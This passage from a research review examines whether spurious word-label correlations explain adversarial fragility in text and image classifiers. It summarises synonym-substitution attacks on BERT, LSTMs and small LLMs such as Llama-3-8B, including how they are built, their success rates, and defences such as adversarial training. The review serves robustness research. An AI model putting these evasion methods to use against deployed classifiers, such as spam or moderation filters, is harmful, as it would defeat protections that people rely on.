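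These accidents become much less likely as words occur more often. If each of the 10,000 words occurred 20 times, only about two would have at least 90% of their occurrences in the positive class. If each occurred 100 times, almost certainly none would.

### The bound and its assumptions

Kuleshov and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general bound. In their model, texts come from two equally common classes, and each word in a text is an independent draw from the word frequencies of its class. Most words are neutral, meaning that they have the same true frequency in both classes. A neutral word counts as spurious if the logarithm of its observed frequency ratio exceeds a threshold γ. With V neutral words, each making up at most a fraction p of all text, the expected number of spurious words is at least

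V (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and D is the size of the training data, measured in words in the proof. For a rare word, σ² is roughly one divided by its expected number of occurrences. The number of spurious words therefore increases with vocabulary size and decreases as each word occurs more often.

The bound is very loose. For the example above, with γ = log 9, it guarantees far less than one spurious word, whereas the exact calculation gives 107. The proof drops a factor of four from σ², and the normal curve is a poor approximation for words that occur only ten times. The bound correctly predicts the direction of the effect but is of little use for estimating its size among the rarest words.

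A second result covers whole texts. Suppose a text has L words, of which at most a share r are informative, each with a weight of at most η. The attacker may make T swaps, and every neutral word has S neutral synonyms. The swaps change the label if each of them gains more than rLη/T. The probability that none of a word's synonyms gains that much is at most

φ = Φ( rLη / (√2 T σ) )^S

The attack then succeeds with at least the probability of getting T or more heads in (1 − r)L tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − φ.

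Suppose a 100-word review has five informative words of weight 1.1 and 95 neutral words with eight synonyms each, and an attacker may swap up to ten words. If each neutral word and synonym occurs ten times in the training data, about 57 of the neutral words have a good enough synonym, and the attack is almost certain to succeed. If each occurs 1,000 times, almost none do, and the guarantee is useless. Real reviews mix common and rare words, so they fall between these two cases.

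Both results matter only if the classifier responds to a spurious word as strongly as the training counts would suggest. This is true of Naive Bayes by construction, but it is an assumption for neural networks. Kuleshov and colleagues cite their experiments in support, but these measure accuracy under attack, not whether individual spurious words change the predictions. The assumption may not always hold, because the UNMASK results show that BERT did not rely on some strong correlations in its training data.

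### The attack and its results

Kuleshov and colleagues call x′ a *synonymous adversarial example* for x if

f(x′) = y′ and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where y′ is the wrong label that the attacker wants and d is a distance that is small when two inputs mean the same. For text, they impose two limits. The average of the word vectors may move only slightly, and a simple language model must give the new text a similar probability (within a factor of about seven; they dropped this limit for spam, which is often ungrammatical anyway).

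The search starts from the original text and tries every permitted single-word replacement, drawn from each word's 20 nearest neighbours that are the same part of speech. It keeps the b versions that most raise the probability of the wrong label and repeats the process from those. It stops when that probability reaches 0.9 or half of the words have changed. This is a beam search of width b, but the experiments used b = 1, so the search took only the best swap at each step.

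The attack typically replaced about 10% of the words. The table shows accuracy in per cent for three of the classifiers. The CNN is a word-level convolutional network.

| Task | Training texts | Classifier | Unedited | Random swaps | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 560,000 | Naive Bayes | 88.0 | 86.8 | 44.5 |
| | | LSTM | 94.7 | 94.5 | 33.2 |
| | | CNN | 94.2 | 94.7 | 34.5 |
| Spam | 67,900 | Naive Bayes | 97.1 | 97.7 | 15.1 |
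| | | LSTM | 99.1 | 98.6 | 39.8 |
| | | CNN | 99.7 | 99.6 | 64.5 |
| Fake news | 5,300 | Naive Bayes | 90.7 | 84.0 | 51.0 |
| | | LSTM | 93.1 | 94.6 | 30.0 |
| | | CNN | 96.0 | 93.3 | 79.6 |

Random swaps did little damage, so the choice of words matters. The theory also predicts that classifiers trained on less data are easier to fool, but in the table the CNN was most robust on the smallest dataset and least robust on the largest. The comparison is rough, since the tasks also differ in text length and in how clearly the words indicate the label.

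If the cues come from the training data, classifiers trained on the same data should share some of them, and edits that fool one should often fool another. On Yelp, edits made to fool Naive Bayes lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 14 points, to 80.8%. Edits aimed at the LSTM itself lowered it by more than 61 points, so most of the damage depended on the particular network. Some of the shared damage may have come from edits that actually weakened the sentiment.

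### Where chance cannot be the cause

The same search also worked against classifiers that distinguish real stretches of mouse genes from copies in which half of the letters had been changed at random. DNA has exact synonyms because several three-letter units encode the same amino acid, so swapping one for another leaves the protein unchanged. The attack cut an LSTM's accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9% and a Naive Bayes classifier's from 88.5% to 8.7%.

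The attack is impressive, but it's weak evidence for the theory. The Naive Bayes model had only 256 features, one for each possible four-letter string, and was trained on 100,000 sequences. Each string must have occurred thousands of times, so chance can hardly have affected the counts. The attack more likely exploited real differences between natural and scrambled DNA. It also worked on networks that classify proteins stored as graphs, just by renumbering the nodes, which rare words can't explain either.

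Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that some correlations are real. "Awfully", for instance, can intensify praise or mean "badly". They also attribute fragility to small changes in a network's word vectors, which can mislead its later layers just as small changes to pixels mislead an image classifier. To test this, they trained the gene LSTM on slightly perturbed vectors. Its accuracy under attack rose from 8.9% to 33.9%, with no loss of accuracy on unedited sequences.

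That recovered 25 of the roughly 86 points lost, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the fragility came from the vectors, because the training may have removed only part of that weakness and may also have made the network rely less on weak cues. Naive Bayes is a cleaner comparison because it has no word vectors, and it still lost 43.5 points on Yelp. Correlations between words and labels are therefore enough to make a classifier fragile, although the experiment does not separate accidental correlations from genuine ones.

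### Choosing substitutes by their link to a label

If cues make a classifier easier to fool, an attacker who knows them should need fewer edits. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) bases an attack on this idea. Its tool, TOKI, collects the words that contribute most to a classifier's predictions and sorts them by whether they are related in meaning to the label. The attack replaces a related word with a similar one that contributes little, and an unrelated word with a similar one that contributes strongly to another label. These contributions, or "word-class correlations", are taken from explanations of the model's predictions, so they measure what the model uses and not merely what the data contain.

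The baseline, A2T, ranks the words to attack in the same way and has the same limits on similarity and grammar, but takes its synonyms from word vectors. TOKI's attack had a higher success rate on ten of eleven datasets and tied on the other, and needed fewer edits on all eleven. On Amazon reviews, it succeeded on 36.2% of attempts with an average of 6.0 edits, compared with 18.7% and 7.3 edits for A2T. Its advantage in success rate was usually smaller, with a median of about five percentage points.

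The result supports the claim that knowing a model's cues speeds up an attack, but not all of these cues are spurious. In one of Tung and colleagues' examples, replacing "banal", a strong legitimate cue, with "insipid", a weaker one, changed the prediction from negative to positive. The two attacks also use different synonym lists, which may explain some of the gap. A cleaner test would use the same list for both and swap only words unrelated to the label.

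### One changed word is often enough

Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, noticed that many successful attacks on BERT changed only one word. For film reviews, single-word changes made up 49% of successful attacks with TextFooler, a widely used synonym attack, and 66% with CLARE, which uses a language model to generate the edits. For news articles, which are longer, the shares were 17% and 39%.

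They then measured what share of correctly classified sentences each word in BERT's vocabulary could flip if it replaced one word at the best position. This took 197 hours on one graphics processor for the news data alone. In film reviews, 95% of the words could flip at least 12.4% of sentences, and the top 0.1% could flip up to 49.4%.

The first of these figures is hard to explain by chance correlations, since 95% of a vocabulary cannot be strongly correlated with the wrong label. A simpler explanation is that the new word replaces the one that decided the prediction. If "dreadful" is the only criticism in a sentence, replacing it with almost any other word will remove the criticism. The much higher figure for the top words suggests that they do influence the prediction themselves. Some of that influence reflects real associations. Putting "online" into business stories repeatedly made BERT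 classify them as technology news, and "online" is a reasonable, if weak, sign of that topic.

An attack using only the 50 most powerful words made BERT misclassify 93.5% of film reviews and 82.7% of news articles. Human raters judged that 93% of the edited reviews and 87% of the edited articles kept their original label. Xu and colleagues also retrained BERT on texts with single-word replacements, including words typical of other labels. This reduced the attack's success rate on news to 33.7%, compared with 66.2% after training on random replacements. The retraining also used gradients to find damaging words, so breaking correlations may not explain all of the improvement.

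### Rare words or misleading words

The theory predicts that the words an attack inserts will be rare and will tend to occur relatively more often under the wrong label. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, report both properties for attacks on BERT. On Yelp, the median word that TextFooler removed occurred 4,240 times in the training data, and the median word it inserted occurred 19 times. With two labels, about half of all neutral words should be relatively more frequent under the correct one. Among the inserted words, the share was 45% for TextFooler and 34% for PWWS, the dictionary-based attack.

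Substitutes therefore do tend to be more frequent under incorrect labels, but for TextFooler the tendency is slight. On news articles with four labels, 25% of its substitutes were most frequent under the correct label, as expected by chance. BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to generate replacements, is an exception for a different reason, because many of its substitutes are common words. On Yelp, its median substitute occurred 3,398 times, and only 36% of its substitutes were more frequent under the correct label. With that many occurrences, a clear imbalance between labels is unlikely to be due to chance.

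In *Less is More*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose a rival account that does not involve labels, in which networks handle rare wording badly because they have seen too little of it. In their tests of six attacks, 93.5% of the successful adversarial examples contained less frequent word pairs than the originals. They then trained classifiers on texts altered to use rarer wording, without using the loss to choose the changes. Average accuracy under attack on IMDB rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, close to the 68.2% from ordinary training on attacked examples.

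This experiment doesn't rule out chance correlations, though. Putting rare synonyms into many texts of both labels also evens out their counts across the labels, so the training would remove accidental cues even if it wasn't designed to.

Rarity alone is not enough to fool a classifier. *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues, 2020) compared PWWS with random synonym swaps on IMDB. The random swaps introduced rarer words than PWWS did, but RoBERTa still classified 87.3% of the reviews correctly, against 41.0% under PWWS. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that people who write word-substitution attacks by hand rely on rarity less than algorithms do, as their substitutes showed the smallest drop in frequency.

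### Whether the swaps preserve meaning

The swapped words are often not synonyms, though all of this assumes they are. In one of Kuleshov and colleagues' own examples, a reviewer complains about the "second worst" Thai food they had ever eaten. The attack changed "worst" to "largest" and "chewy" to "succulent", so a classifier could reasonably rate the edited review as less negative.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps made by PWWS and found that only 20.2% replaced a word with a synonym for its sense in that sentence. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits but "urge" does not, although the dictionary lists both. They also checked the type of word vectors that Kuleshov and colleagues used. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours, an average of 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense. This standard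 is strict because it rejects acceptable substitutes that the dictionary doesn't list. Researchers still define synonyms by distance between word vectors, as Bouri and colleagues do in their certified defence.

Human ratings of adversarial edits depend on the question asked. Kuleshov and colleagues asked people how similar the original and edited texts were, and 57% of the Yelp pairs scored four or five out of five. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning. Hauser and colleagues asked this about individual swaps, which they showed with the surrounding words. On average, raters at least somewhat agreed that the meaning was preserved for 24% of TextFooler's swaps and 13% of PWWS's. An attack usually makes several swaps, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if every swap passed. They estimated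 that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks were invalid by that measure.

They also found a flaw in TextFooler, which compared each edited text with the previous version instead of the original, so the meaning could drift a little with every swap. Fixing this cut TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 90.5% to 49.2%, and stricter similarity limits cut it to 11.1%.

However, an attack only has to preserve the correct label, so a swap can change a sentence's meaning and still be valid. When Kuleshov and colleagues asked people to label 100 Yelp reviews, accuracy was 93% on the originals and 87% on the edited versions. The LSTM's accuracy fell by more than 61 points under the same attack. Invalid edits can explain some of the models' errors, but people made far fewer errors on the edited reviews. Invalid edits are more common in other attacks. Xu and colleagues' raters found that TextFooler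 preserved the label in only 69% of film reviews.

### More data, pretraining and larger models

A larger collection of texts brings in new words, many of them rare, so chance correlations can persist even though the theory predicts that more data should remove them for any fixed list of words. An attacker who can choose among synonyms needs only a few of these rare words.

Pretraining should help in another way. Most rare words appear in the texts used to pretrain BERT, so it relies less on ten labelled examples to learn their meaning. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on IMDB, BERT had an accuracy of 34.7% under PWWS, against about 2% for networks without pretraining. Under LocalSearch, which searches more thoroughly, BERT's accuracy was 3.5%, so most of the advantage disappeared.

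Large language models allow a sharper test, because they can classify texts without any training on labelled examples of the task. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) attacked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B in this setting. They asked the model how confident it was, kept the synonym swaps that lowered its confidence, and changed at most five words. The attack succeeded on 18% to 46% of the texts that the models had classified correctly. The highest rate was on yes-or-no questions, which Llama answered correctly only 60% of the time before the attack. On short film reviews, the rates were 20% for Llama and 18% for Mistral. Both are small models from around 2024, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

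The swaps are again of doubtful quality. In one review, "a refreshingly serious look at young women" became "a blithely serious heed at young women", and Llama's answer changed from positive to negative. There was no labelled training set, so chance correlations between words and labels in one cannot have caused the change. Any misleading associations must have come from the models' general training, where "look" occurs far too often for chance to matter, though "blithely" is rarer.

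## Linear models and image classifiers where the two kinds of robustness conflict

Many image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks depend more on backgrounds than ordinary classifiers do. If spurious correlations make classifiers fragile, training that reduces the fragility should also reduce reliance on spurious cues, so this prediction often fails. Researchers have tested it mainly on images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly and an experimenter can replace an animal's background without changing the animal. In a simple linear model, one can calculate why training against attacks can increase reliance on spurious cues.

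### The causal account of adversarial images

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2022), in *CausalAdv*, make the causal claim without reservation: the origin of adversarial vulnerability is that networks focus too much on spurious correlations. In their causal graph, an image X has two independent causes. One is its content C, meaning whatever matters for the task, and the other is its style S, meaning everything else, such as lighting and texture. Only the content determines the label Y:

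C → X ← S, C → Y

The attacker then adds a perturbation E, calculated from the image, the label and the network's parameters.

Style is independent of the label here until the image is observed, so it is not a confounder, unlike the type of reviewer in the graph for film reviews. Suppose a photo shows a dark shape, which could be a black animal or a brown one in poor light. Light and fur colour are independent, but given the dark shape, learning that the light was poor makes a black animal less likely. The style therefore becomes informative about the label, and a network can learn to use it.

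The argument then goes by elimination. A perturbation too small to see does not change a person's answer, so it has not changed the content, and the network must be reacting to something else. Zhang and colleagues split the label's distribution by style:

P(Y | X) = Σₛ P(s | X) P(Y | X, s)

A tiny perturbation can hardly change the style either, so the first factor stays about the same and only the second, the association between style and label for a given image, can change much. They conclude that an attacker produces images in which this association is very different from the natural one, and that a network fitted to the natural association will fail on those images.

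This reasoning overlooks that a network may misjudge content that looks unchanged to a person. It may rely on the shape of an animal's ears, which is a legitimate sign, and still misjudge that shape when the pixels change slightly. The classifier that handles "dreadful" correctly but fails on "dredful" has the same problem. Such errors can occur even if the model has learned no link between style and label.

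The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose extends *adversarial training*, which means training on attacked examples. Averaged over the training images, the loss is

CE(h(X + E), Y) + γ CE(h(X), Y) + λ [ CE(g(s(X + E)), Y) + β CE(g(s(X)), Y) ]

CE is the cross-entropy, h is the main classifier, and g is a second classifier that predicts the label from an estimate s of the image's style. The styles have no labels, so the method estimates them from the directions in the network's internal representation that the main classifier does not use. The first term alone is ordinary adversarial training. The terms in brackets are meant to make the association between style and label the same on attacked and unattacked images.

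On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the extra terms raised accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack from 51.9% to 54.4% but lowered accuracy on unedited photos from 83.6% to 80.4%. Added to TRADES, another form of adversarial training, they raised accuracy under the same attack by 0.9 points, with almost no loss on unedited photos. With a larger network and AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, the gains were 2.0 and 1.6 points. Zhang and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack that took the new terms into account, and it lowered accuracy only from 51.82% to 51.68%. Running the ordinary attack for 100 steps lowered it more, to 48.05%.

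The method therefore improves modestly on adversarial training. The improvement is weaker evidence for the diagnosis, because none of these figures measures whether the network relies less on style. The terms in brackets may even increase that reliance, since they reward the network for being able to predict the label from the style of an attacked image.

### The loss of a linear model under attack

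Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi reply in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that the causal claim is incomplete. They begin with a model simple enough to solve. It predicts a number Y from a list of features X that follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The true relation is

Y = ⟨X, θ_opt⟩ + W

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and W is random noise with variance σ_w². The weights θ_opt are zero for every spurious feature, so those features are correlated with Y only through the core ones. The model predicts ⟨X, θ⟩ with weights θ of its own, and an attacker may add any perturbation δ whose size ‖δ‖ₚ is at most ε.

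There are three common ways to measure that size. An ℓ∞ attack limits the largest change to any one feature, an ℓ1 attack limits the sum of all the changes, and an ℓ2 attack limits the square root of the sum of their squares. The loss under attack follows in four steps:

1. Let r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the error without an attack. The perturbation can shift the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (this is Hölder's inequality). The attacker can always reach that limit in the direction that makes the error worse, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
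2. The average of this over the data is E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖_q E|r| + ε²‖θ‖_q².
3. The error r is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ² = (θ − θ_opt)ᵀ Σ (θ − θ_opt) + σ_w². So E[r²] = σ² and E|r| = c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798.
4. Completing the square, with c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.363, gives

L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖_q)²

Here σ is the size of the model's ordinary error, and ε‖θ‖_q is the furthest the attacker can push the prediction. Without an attacker, ε is zero, the loss is σ², and the best weights are θ_opt, which ignore the spurious features. With an attacker, weights with a larger ordinary error can have a lower loss if their ‖θ‖_q is smaller. Spreading the weight over more features, including spurious ones, can reduce ‖θ‖_q.

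Whether spreading weight across features helps depends on the attack. Against an ℓ1 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the largest absolute weight, so spreading helps a lot. Against an ℓ2 attack, ‖θ‖_q is the square root of the sum of squared weights, and spreading still helps. Against an ℓ∞ attack, ‖θ‖_q is the sum of the absolute weights, which stays the same when weight moves from one feature to another, so spreading does not help.

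### One core and one spurious feature

Take one core and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the attacker's budget is ε = 0.5, and θ_opt = (1, 0). Compare the true weights with a model that has moved 0.4 of the weight to the spurious feature. The ordinary error of the second model has variance

σ² = 0.4² + 0.4² − 2 × 0.9 × 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.042

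compared with 0.01 for the first. Under an ℓ2 attack, the norm of its weights is √(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.721, so its loss is 0.363 × 0.042 + (0.798 × 0.205 + 0.5 × 0.721)² ≈ 0.290. The other entries follow in the same way.

| Situation | Loss with weights (1, 0) | Loss with weights (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| ℓ1 attack | 0.340 | 0.230 |
| ℓ2 attack | 0.340 | 0.290 |
| ℓ∞ attack | 0.340 | 0.456 |
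| No attack, correlation drops to zero | 0.010 | 0.330 |

Relying on the spurious feature improves the model's performance under an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack and worsens it under an ℓ∞ attack. Smaller weights do not fully explain the advantage. A model that uses only the core feature can also shrink its weight, but even at the best weight, about 0.93, its loss under the ℓ2 attack is still 0.322.

The bottom row shows that if the spurious feature stops correlating with the core one, the second model's ordinary loss rises almost eightfold, while the first model's does not change. If an ℓ2 attack were added to the broken correlation, the second model's loss would be about 0.79, more than twice the first's. So relying on the spurious feature makes the model more robust to attack only as long as the correlation holds.

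The ℓ∞ result depends on the spurious feature's scale, because small changes cannot easily erase a large, conspicuous cue. Suppose the feature's standard deviation is three times as large, at 3. The model then needs only a third of the weight, 0.133, to get the same information from it, while the attacker can still shift it by only 0.5. The loss under the ℓ∞ attack falls from 0.456 to 0.296, and relying on the spurious feature helps again.

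Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they minimised the loss for two core and three spurious features. The spurious features' share of the squared weights grew with the ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack budget. For ℓ1 attacks, this share levels off at the proportion of features that are spurious, because the best defence against a strong attacker is to weight all features about equally. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the model relied on the spurious features only after they had been scaled up.

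The derivation assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, which is roughly true of an animal and its background but not of an object and its colour. It also concerns the average loss over the whole distribution, so it does not cover networks trained on a limited number of examples.

### Twenty networks and their backgrounds

To see whether real networks behave like this, Moayeri and colleagues examined twenty adversarially trained ResNets, a common type of image classifier. The networks came in two sizes and were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, with five limits on perturbation size for each attack type.

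One test used ImageNet-9, in which researchers pasted objects from nine broad classes onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another photo of the same class, and in the other from a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second is the *background gap*. Nine of the ten ℓ2 models and five of the ten ℓ∞ models had a larger gap than the ordinary network. The larger ResNet trained with the highest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds became random, compared with 9.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

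The Waterbirds dataset contains images of land birds and water birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, and in 95% of the training images the scene matches the bird. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on this dataset, so the earlier layers kept what they had learned from adversarial training. The difference in accuracy between matching and mismatched test images was larger than in the ordinary network for all ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models.

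These images are artificial, but ObjectNet consists of real photos of household objects, taken in people's homes with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos (from 75.8% to 54.5% in the most extreme of the larger ResNets), so a fair comparison uses ObjectNet accuracy as a share of ImageNet accuracy. This share was lower for the adversarially trained models. The equivalent share for photos with added noise or blur, which affect the object and the background alike, hardly changed. This suggests that the broken correlations caused the extra loss on ObjectNet, although unfamiliar viewpoints may also have contributed.

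There is good evidence that ℓ2 training increases reliance on spurious features. The larger gaps recurred in five other types of network, and lower overall accuracy is unlikely to explain them, since a less accurate model has fewer correct answers to lose. For ℓ∞ training, five out of ten and six out of ten are about what we would expect if it had no consistent effect on reliance. In some wider ResNets, ℓ∞ training reduced the gap. Moayeri and colleagues say that their theory does not explain this reduction, because it shows how a model can learn to ignore a spurious feature under ℓ∞ attacks but not why it would rely on one less than an ordinary model does.

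### A colour cue that helps under attack

In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues reversed the order, adding a spurious cue to the data and then checking whether the network became easier to fool. They tinted CIFAR-10 images, making most photos from five classes slightly redder and most from the other five slightly greener. They varied how reliably the tint matched the class, from no link to a match in 19 of every 20 images. They trained the networks without adversarial examples and tested them on images with the same tints.

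Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the correlation. Part of this gain is expected, because a cue that narrows ten classes to five also helps on unattacked images. But the difference in accuracy between the strongest cue and no cue was up to four times as large under attack as on unattacked images. The results were similar when the cue was brightness instead of colour.

The size of the cue is a likely explanation. The tint raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about eight times the change per pixel that Zhang and colleagues allowed their attacker (8/255). An attacker with a limit that small can disturb the fine detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog but cannot turn a red photo green. The network can therefore still use the tint when attacked, though it would do badly on photos with the tints swapped.

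The experiment is contrived, but it refutes the claim that relying on a spurious cue always makes a classifier more fragile. The argument for that claim depends on the attacker's edits being able to change the cue, which they cannot do here. Higher accuracy under attack also does not show that a causal method has reduced reliance on spurious cues, because increasing that reliance can produce the same gain.

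The two papers conflict only in part, because they use "spurious" for different things. In Zhang and colleagues' graph, style and content are independent, so the graph cannot represent a background that usually appears with a class. Moayeri and colleagues study backgrounds and tints of this kind, and they accept that these may be distinct from the features that others blame for adversarial vulnerability. A network could be fragile because it relies on faint pixel patterns that an attacker can easily change, and still gain some protection from relying on the background.

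### When perturbed training data reduce the reliance

In their 2026 study of adversarial perturbations, Wang and colleagues looked for the conditions under which the conflict disappears. Their data have two normally distributed features, one that always agrees with the label and one that agrees with it in a fraction ζ of cases. Each feature has a separability, which is the distance between its two clusters relative to their spread. Features with higher separability are easier to learn.

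Full adversarial training is hard to analyse mathematically because the attack changes whenever the model does, so they split it into two stages. They fit a linear classifier to clean data, use it to perturb those data, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then test whether the second classifier is more accurate than the first on balanced data, where the spurious feature agrees with the label half the time.

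With ℓ∞ perturbations, accuracy on the balanced data often rises when the spurious correlation is moderate. When the correlation is very strong, accuracy rises only if the core feature is the easier one to learn. With ℓ2 perturbations, accuracy shows no consistent gain. Simulations matched the theory, including those of full adversarial training, in which the perturbations change at every step.

ℓ∞ perturbations behave like this because they shift every feature against the label by the same amount, which removes a larger share of a weak signal than of a strong one. For a rough calculation, suppose the core feature averages 1 in the positive class, and the spurious feature averages 2 when it agrees with the label and −2 when it does not. If the spurious feature agrees 70% of the time, its average there is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8. A shift of 0.01 then removes 1% of the core signal and 1.25%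 of the spurious one, so the second classifier moves towards the core feature. If the spurious feature agrees 95% of the time, its average is 1.8 and the same shift removes only 0.56% of it, so the classifier moves towards the spurious feature.

This may help explain the mixed results for the ℓ∞ models, but nobody has checked that on real images. Wang and colleagues used only artificial data in their experiments, partly because separability is hard to measure in photographs, and their theoretical results apply to a very small perturbation.

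### From pixels to words

Neither Moayeri and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested language models, so any lesson for text is an inference. If a linear classifier gives each word a weight, an attacker who adds or deletes k words can shift its score by at most the sum of the k largest weights. With weights of (1, 0), changing one word can shift the score by 1, but with weights of (0.6, 0.4), it can shift the score by only 0.6. With two changes, the limit is 1 in both cases. An attack that can change only a few words therefore acts like an ℓ1 attack, against which spreading weight onto spurious cues helps, while one that can change every useful word acts like an ℓ∞ attack, against which it does not.

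Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, built a training method on this same sum. For each training example, they assumed that an opponent deletes the K features that contribute most to the right answer, and minimised the resulting loss. With 50 training emails, their spam filters made fewer errors than a standard linear classifier when words were missing from the test emails. On one author's mail, the advantage disappeared after about 20 of the 185 terms were deleted. They did not examine whether the weight had moved to spurious words, so the experiment supports only the part of the inference about spreading.

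*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022) gives theoretical support for a limit of this kind. It studies an attacker who can change a fixed number of the d features by any amount. As d grows, a suitable classifier can fully compensate for fewer than roughly √d changes, and beyond that point no classifier does better than guessing. For 10,000 features the threshold would be around 100, though information is spread much less evenly across real words than across the features in the theorem.

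Spreading the weight evenly does not guarantee robustness, however. In *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained 200 linear spam filters and found almost no correlation between how even a filter's weights were and how many words an attacker had to change to get past it. They suggest that evenness fails as a measure because it ignores which words occur in the emails.

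Words are also easier for an attacker to change than tints. Inserting the single word "nobody" adds a strong cue for contradiction, so relying on that cue offers a model no protection. The analogy works better for cues that are spread across a text, such as its length or the overlap between two sentences. A model that relied on the length of a review might resist synonym swaps better but fail on a collection of reviews where length is unrelated to the label.

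There appears to be no published experiment on language models like the one with the tinted photos, and none that measures accuracy under attack along with reliance on a known cue before and after adversarial training. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) treats dataset biases and adversarial robustness as separate lines of research, and this separation may be one reason such experiments are missing.

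The closest experiment is evidence against a conflict. In *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained BERT on MNLI while slightly perturbing its word vectors, then tested it on HANS, where word overlap no longer indicates entailment. Ordinary training gave 55.4% accuracy, and three forms of adversarial training gave 62.0%, 62.5% and 65.8%. The best of them pushes each example towards a wrong label drawn at random, with more weight on the mistakes the model makes more often.

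These gains suggest less reliance on overlap, but BERT may instead have become better at the task overall, since the same training also raised its accuracy on MNLI itself, from 84.5% to 86.2% with the best method. The perturbations were tiny, at most 0.00001 for each number in a word vector. Pereira and colleagues did not report accuracy under word-level attacks, so the experiment covers only one of the two kinds of robustness.

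In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested methods designed to improve either adversarial or out-of-distribution robustness on benchmarks for both. The two kinds of robustness were uncorrelated in LLaMA2-7b, negatively correlated in the larger LLaMA2-13b and positively correlated in Mixtral. Three models are too few to establish a trend with size, and out-of-distribution data can differ from the training data in many ways besides a spurious correlation that no longer holds.

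## Language models made harder to flip without removing cues

Several defences make text classifiers harder to fool but were not designed to remove spurious cues. A causal method has to outperform them against the same attacks before its gains can be credited to its causal component. Most of these defences date from 2019 to 2023 and were built for models about the size of BERT, so they are now more useful as baselines than as practical protection.

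### Fine-tuning through prompts

The usual way to turn RoBERTa into a classifier is to replace the part that predicts words with a small new network, called a classification head, which starts with random weights and is trained together with the rest of the model. Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, kept the word predictor instead. RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks during pretraining, so they added a template such as "This movie is ___" to each text and read the class from the word the model rated most likely in the blank. "Great" might stand for positive and "terrible" for negative.

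With K templates and a set A_y of answer words for each class y, the score of a class is

score(y) = (1/K) Σₖ max over a in A_y of zₖ(a)

where zₖ(a) is the model's raw score for the word a in template k. The class with the highest score wins. Unlike ordinary prompting, which leaves the model unchanged, this method trains all the weights on the full training set.

Raman and colleagues compared it with adversarial training, in which they shifted the word vectors one step in the direction that most increases the loss and trained on the shifted vectors. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent under TextFooler, the synonym attack.

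| Task | Standard | Standard with adversarial training | Prompts | Prompts with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 40.2 | 44.0 | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| News topics (AG News) | 42.9 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 28.2 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 52.2 |

Prompts alone beat adversarial training on all three tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy on unedited texts. Across four attacks, one of which used misspellings, they scored an average of 8 points higher than standard fine-tuning. On SST-2 and AG News, combining prompts with adversarial training produced a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains, so the two methods probably correct different weaknesses.

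As in other studies, some of the edits were bad. Raman and colleagues showed BoolQ examples to graduate students, who correctly answered 85% of the originals and 74% of the edited versions, all of which had fooled the most robust model in the table. Bad edits therefore explain some of the model's errors, but most were real mistakes.

### Where the gain comes from

Part of the gain comes from averaging predictions across templates. On BoolQ, a single template raised accuracy under TextFooler from 28.2% to 35.9%, and four templates raised it to 42.9%. About half of the improvement therefore comes from forcing the attacker to fool several predictions at once, which would help whatever caused the model's mistakes.

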